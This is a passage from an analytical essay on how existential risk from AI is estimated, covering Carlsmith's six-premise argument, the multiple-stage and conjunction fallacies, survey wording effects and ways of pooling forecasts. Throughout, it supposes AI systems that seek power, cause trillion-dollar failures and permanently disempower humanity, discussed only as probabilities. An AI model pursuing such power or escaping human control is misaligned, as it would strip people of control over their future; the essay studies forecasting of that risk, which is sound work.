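Carlsmith had tried a shorter version in an appendix, with three premises: the technology arrives by 2070, safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and deployed dangerous systems cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering people. This version also gave about 5%. If the number of steps had determined the result, halving that number should have raised the estimate. Carlsmith calls this a weak check, and someone who already has a total in mind can easily choose three numbers that reproduce it.

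Soares tried both versions himself. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six premises he wrote 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had predicted that the longer list would give a lower number, and he takes the difference as a sign that he was making the mistake too. But the difference is only 8 percentage points, and it comes from one person who expected to find it. His 69% also shows that multiplying six probabilities doesn't have to give a low result.

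A skeptic can also add stages on purpose to lower the estimate. Yudkowsky warns about this temptation, though neither Kaufman nor Carlsmith, the people he and Soares criticized, fits the description well. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had passed a threshold he set in advance. Carlsmith argues that three premises are close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

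### Stages that can be skipped

A product is also too low if the outcome does not require every stage on the list. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in the sixth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate who does well in the fifth stage has a 50% chance of winning the nomination outright and otherwise has a 50% chance in a convention fight. The chance of getting through the end of the race is then:

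0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

Using 75% instead of 50% for the last stage raises Silver's total from 1.6% to 2.3%. This correction is much smaller than the one for weak conditioning, and Yudkowsky did not think skipped stages were critical to the forecast.

For AI risk, the equivalent is a catastrophe that happens even though one of Carlsmith's premises is false, for example after an accidental deployment. Carlsmith doubts that such cases contribute more than half of the risk from AI systems that seek power. He points out that almost any story of an AI takeover includes a trillion dollars of damage and a loss of human control, so these premises would rarely be false in a takeover. He thinks the premises about incentives and the difficulty of making AI safe could more easily be false in one.

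### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more steps

Carlsmith's appendix also rewords the argument positively and puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 95%. Soares does not find this reassuring, because the positive version lets humanity survive if any one of the premises fails. If each of six premises has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of survival is 63 in 64, which is 1 minus the result of the original calculation. Carlsmith replied that he reworded the argument for a different reason, because people may think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability.

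Soares wants forecasters to try an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture that takes safety seriously (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival, although Soares says the numbers are not his own. In this argument, the same habit of giving moderate probabilities makes catastrophe look likely.

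Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. Suppose survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 40% chance otherwise. The total chance of survival is then:

22.5% + (77.5% × 40%) = 53.5%

So Soares's list can exaggerate the danger in the same way that Carlsmith's can understate it. The list of survival conditions gives an upper limit on the probability of survival only if every condition is necessary.

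In his review, Lifland makes a similar argument with an analogy to board games. Players often think about "win conditions", positions from which they are very likely to win. For AI, a win condition would be a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that takes power from humanity. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one particular system and ask whether it will cause a disaster, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. To use invented numbers, if 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be only about 36%.

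Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people misuse safe AI systems. Lifland answered that forecasters could still study which states are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

Arguments for a high risk can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a later dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a pessimist argues that some two dozen things will change once AI systems become too powerful for people to correct, and that developers cannot prepare for all of them on the first try. The other character asks whether he is using the kind of reasoning he has criticized elsewhere. If the correct probability of success is 90%, splitting it into 24 steps and giving each one 95% yields only 29%. Each step would need about 99.6%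 to yield 90%. She says someone could likewise have treated drawing hands, birds and pleasing color combinations as separate problems and concluded that image generators would never work.

One commenter on the dialogue defended the multiplication formula but said people misuse it by treating optional stages as required and by failing to update the probability of later stages on the earlier ones. The commenter suggested updating on developers' track records, since developers who repeatedly notice problems only after they occur are less likely to prevent the next one, while a record of preventing problems in advance is a reason for some hope. The disagreement then depends on evidence about AI developers, which counting the steps does not provide.

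### The Good Judgment exercise

The largest set of answers to Carlsmith's premises comes from Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed his report individually, in a project that Open Philanthropy later funded. They later discussed the questions as a team, and other superforecasters joined. A final round took place in May 2023.

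| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology arrives | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safety is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' stated total is about five times the product of their medians. This looks like the fallacy at work, but medians need not multiply, even if every individual does the arithmetic correctly. Three invented forecasters and two steps are enough to show this:

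| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Second forecaster | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Third forecaster | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 0.16, but the median of the three products is 0.36. The product of the medians can also be the larger figure. In the first round of the Good Judgment exercise, in 2022, the medians multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median stated total was 0.3%.

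A fairer test compares each person's total with the product of that person's own answers. Most of the superforecasters' totals in 2022 roughly matched their products, as most of the earlier reviewers' totals had, but two were far higher. One forecaster gave a total of 15% with answers that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with answers that multiply to less than 0.01%. Each total equals that forecaster's answer for premise 5, so these two may have understood the question differently.

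Good Judgment's survey also addressed the fallacy directly by asking forecasters whether their product differed much from the probability they would have given without the steps, and in which direction. Even a careful answer is hard to interpret, because someone who has just calculated a product may struggle to ignore it.

The forecasters also answered a less detailed question. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks, would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% risk, more than double their total for Carlsmith's scenario. Some of the increase should come from the extra 130 years and from catastrophes that do not fit the six premises, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of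 dropping the steps.

Reluctance to give extreme numbers does not explain the superforecasters' low result very well. Their 5% for premise 5 is already extreme, and replacing it with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the product from 0.2% to 1.7%. Weak conditioning could be part of the explanation, if they did not fully imagine a world where AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. They may also have good reasons to expect people to regain control after such a failure.

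## The case that scenario lists and survey wording distort the estimate

Describing a catastrophe as a long chain of steps can lead people to underestimate its probability, while a vivid story can lead them to overestimate it. Their estimates also change with the number of scenarios they see and the wording of a survey question. These effects distort the probabilities before anyone multiplies or adds them.

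### Detailed stories

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more probable, because it requires the suspension and an invasion as well. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means: multiply n answers together and take the nth root.)

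The professionals' error is known as the conjunction fallacy, and students made it too when asked about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The students gave a probability of 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one that followed an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 30% of the time. The chance of both is then 0.3%, but a forecaster who has just thought about the 30% will tend to guess higher. Someone reading a story about an AI takeover can make the same mistake by judging how well the ending follows from the beginning. Carlsmith's method guards against this because it multiplies probabilities, and the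 product can't exceed any of them.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a real danger they had overlooked. If so, the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the detailed story improved the forecast. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth.

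In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews another objection, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking for percentages is not enough to remove the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a larger number for the second group, even though it is part of the first.

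Pointing out that one event includes the other seems to help more. In a game with dice, most people preferred to bet on a longer sequence rather than a shorter one it contained. When the psychologists showed 88 other students an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument. A survey on AI risk could similarly put the detailed scenario next to the broader event and explain that the event includes the scenario.

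### Longer lists

People tend to judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen. The list leaves the event unchanged, unlike adding detail to a story, which makes the event narrower. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this "unpacking effect" by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. For example, people usually give a higher probability to "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death from an accident", though both describe the same event.

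In the theory, each description has a level of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

judged P(H) = support for H / (support for H + support for A)

Suppose catastrophe has a support of 1 and survival has a support of 9, so the judged risk is 10%. If a list of AI disasters doubles the support for catastrophe, the judged risk rises to 2/11, or 18%. If a list of ways to survive doubles the support for survival instead, the risk falls to 1/19, or 5%. So the direction of the distortion depends on which outcome the questioner breaks into parts.

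Estimates can add up to too much even when people have no reason to take the list as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit was unrelated to family size, but the average answers for the different digits still totaled more than 100%.

Experience does not seem to remove the effect. In another experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people read about a fictional case. Some first considered five ways the person could have left the search area, while others first considered the ways the person could still be inside it. The first group gave a higher probability that the person was outside the area.

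Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for two cases that cover every possibility sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, whereas the original theory predicts exactly 100%. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for unpacking by cutting every estimate by a fixed amount.

### Many routes to disaster

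A long list can inflate a calculated total as well as an intuitive one. Suppose someone names ten routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. A 5% chance sounds modest, so readers may accept it for each of ten routes without much thought. If the correct figure is 1% per route, the total is only 9.6%.

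Independence matters here too, but a shared cause has the opposite effect from the one it has on a chain of stages. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely hard to control. In that case each route has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, and otherwise none of them does. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the law of total probability gives:

0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) + 0.9 × 0 = 10%

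The total is a quarter of the earlier one because the catastrophes now mostly happen in the same futures. If ten routes to catastrophe each have a 5% probability, the total can be anywhere from 5%, if they always occur together, to 50%, if no two can occur together.

The routes in published lists overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human values) and systemic risks, such as growing dependence on AI. It warns that these are "not cleanly separable", since someone could misuse AI by corrupting the training of another system, which then becomes misaligned. Adding the categories' probabilities would count that future twice. Assigning each future to the danger that comes first would avoid this, much as sorting by the first false premise did for Carlsmith's argument.

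Some arguments for a high risk rely on the number of routes to failure without estimating their probabilities. Growiec and Prettner describe an "Anna Karenina principle", that there is one way to specify the right goals for an AI system and many ways to get them wrong. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that failure is likely. Most people dial a ten-digit phone number correctly even though there are billions of ways to misdial it.

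### What a list leaves out

The opposite problem arises when a list is too short. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in 1978 with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. Their example was a car that fails to start. Participants who saw a tree with several of the main causes missing should have moved the probability of those causes to the branch for "all other problems", but they moved too little. *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict.

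Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The main one was availability, meaning that people find it hard to think of causes that are not in front of them. Ambiguity about which causes belong in which branch made the problem worse.

For AI risk, this error makes the total too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster attributes 4 percentage points of risk to misalignment, 3 to misuse, 3 to a gradual loss of human control, and 1 to everything else, for a total of 11%. A second forecaster has the same beliefs but receives a list without gradual loss of control. The second forecaster should then assign 4 points to everything else. If they assign only 2, their total is 9% instead of 11%.

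The largest survey to offer AI researchers an "other" option is hard to interpret. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved. Only 115 people added an "other" scenario, and 75% of them thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The rest may have found the list complete or may not have wanted to write anything. The question also measured concern, which depends on both how likely a scenario is and how bad it would be.

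A list can also omit the possibility that the reasoning behind it is wrong. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed handling this with a partition of two cases:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

The second term can make up most of the total when an argument yields a very small number. Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's scenario was 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's original 5%, the total is about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his estimate. Thorstad may already have allowed for this possibility, in which case adding the term would count it twice.

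The formula can also lower high estimates. If someone's argument implies a 95% risk, but they think there is a 10% chance the argument is flawed and that the risk would then be 5%, they should report 86%.

### How surveys word the question

Many published figures come from asking people directly for a total, which avoids lists and chains but makes the wording of the question very important. The October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is a good test because it randomly assigned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

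| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second question is narrower than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way for AI advances to cause such an outcome. Its median should therefore be no higher, but it was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The 2022 edition had the same medians with much smaller groups. As in the Istanbul experiment, different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

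The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. The means differ by only 3.2 percentage points, although chance is unlikely to explain the gap in samples this large.

In *FAQ*, a 2025 defense of the survey's methods, Grace considers the results robust because every version had a median of at least 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the figure. She wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 edition were coming soon.

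Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance for every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are almost 70 years apart. One possible reason is the design of the occupations question, which first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

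This matters for any estimate that starts with the chance that advanced AI arrives by a certain date. For 2070, the date in Carlsmith's report, the tasks question implies a chance above 50%, while the occupations question implies one below 50%.

The researchers also cite a more extreme case from 2023, when Karger and others asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format, and were far lower when people saw example odds for other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce this effect, but they did not test this in their survey.

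Who answers the question can affect the estimate more than how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the broad question. Before the event, the audience's median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, answered in ranges, and responded more than two years after the researchers, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

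Some survey questions ask for something other than the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched each of three scenarios. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as the scenario's probability, then changed the wording in November 2025 after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of that scenario winning the most votes would be zero, because at least one of the other two would have more. Using 23% as the scenario's weight in the law of total probability would therefore be a mistake.

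### Pooling the answers

In the 2023 survey, the same answers to the broad question have a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The mean and median are different ways of pooling, or combining many people's probabilities into one, so a report that uses either figure has chosen a pooling method.

The mean has a direct connection to the law of total probability. Treat "respondent 1 is right", "respondent 2 is right" and so on as the cases, with weights w that add up to 1. If respondent i gives the catastrophe a probability of pᵢ, the law says:

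P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Equal weights give the ordinary mean. This interpretation assumes that exactly one respondent is right, so it too omits a possible case, in which everyone is wrong.

Medians and geometric means do not follow the law of total probability. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 1% risk and the other with a 49% risk. The law gives 25%. Another popular method, taking the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), gives 9%. Someone who relied on the 9% would refuse a bet that pays $80 if the catastrophe happens and costs $20 if it doesn't, although the bet gains $5 on average.

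The median is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a few extreme answers. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds say it outperformed both in two large evaluations of forecasts, but they recommend the arithmetic mean when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, which is the situation the law of total probability describes.

### Mixing answers from different people

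An entry in the Future Fund's 2022 essay contest on AI risk shows how much pooling can matter. Its author surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in the subject, using a six-step argument adapted from Carlsmith's. For each step, a simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random, and it multiplied the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

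The author's headline estimate was 1.6%, and the essay attributes this low figure to uncertainty about the steps. One very low answer ruins a product, and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. This is a good explanation of why most of the products are small. But the law of total probability also counts the rare simulations with a high risk, and their average is much higher than 1.6%. The author's figures make it possible to separate the effects of two choices:

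| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Most of the reduction comes from the choice of average. Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by six or more, while mixing the answers reduces the mean by less than half. If the answers to the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about the steps does not by itself lower the mean.

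The most serious reply concerned the independence assumption. A commenter imagined one person who gives 10% at all six steps and another who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers gives an average of 54.5% at each step, which multiplies over six steps to only 2.6%. The simulation therefore includes people who are optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the next, when the real disagreement is between an optimist and a pessimist.

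The author agreed that this was the essay's biggest limitation. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, though mainly around one step. The author estimated that the problem might cut the result by about half.

The author also argued that funders most need to know whether we live in one of the many possible worlds with a low risk or one of the few with a very high risk, and that any single average hides this. That argument does not depend on the 1.6% figure. In the simulations, the most informative step was whether people could contain an AI system that had started to seek power.
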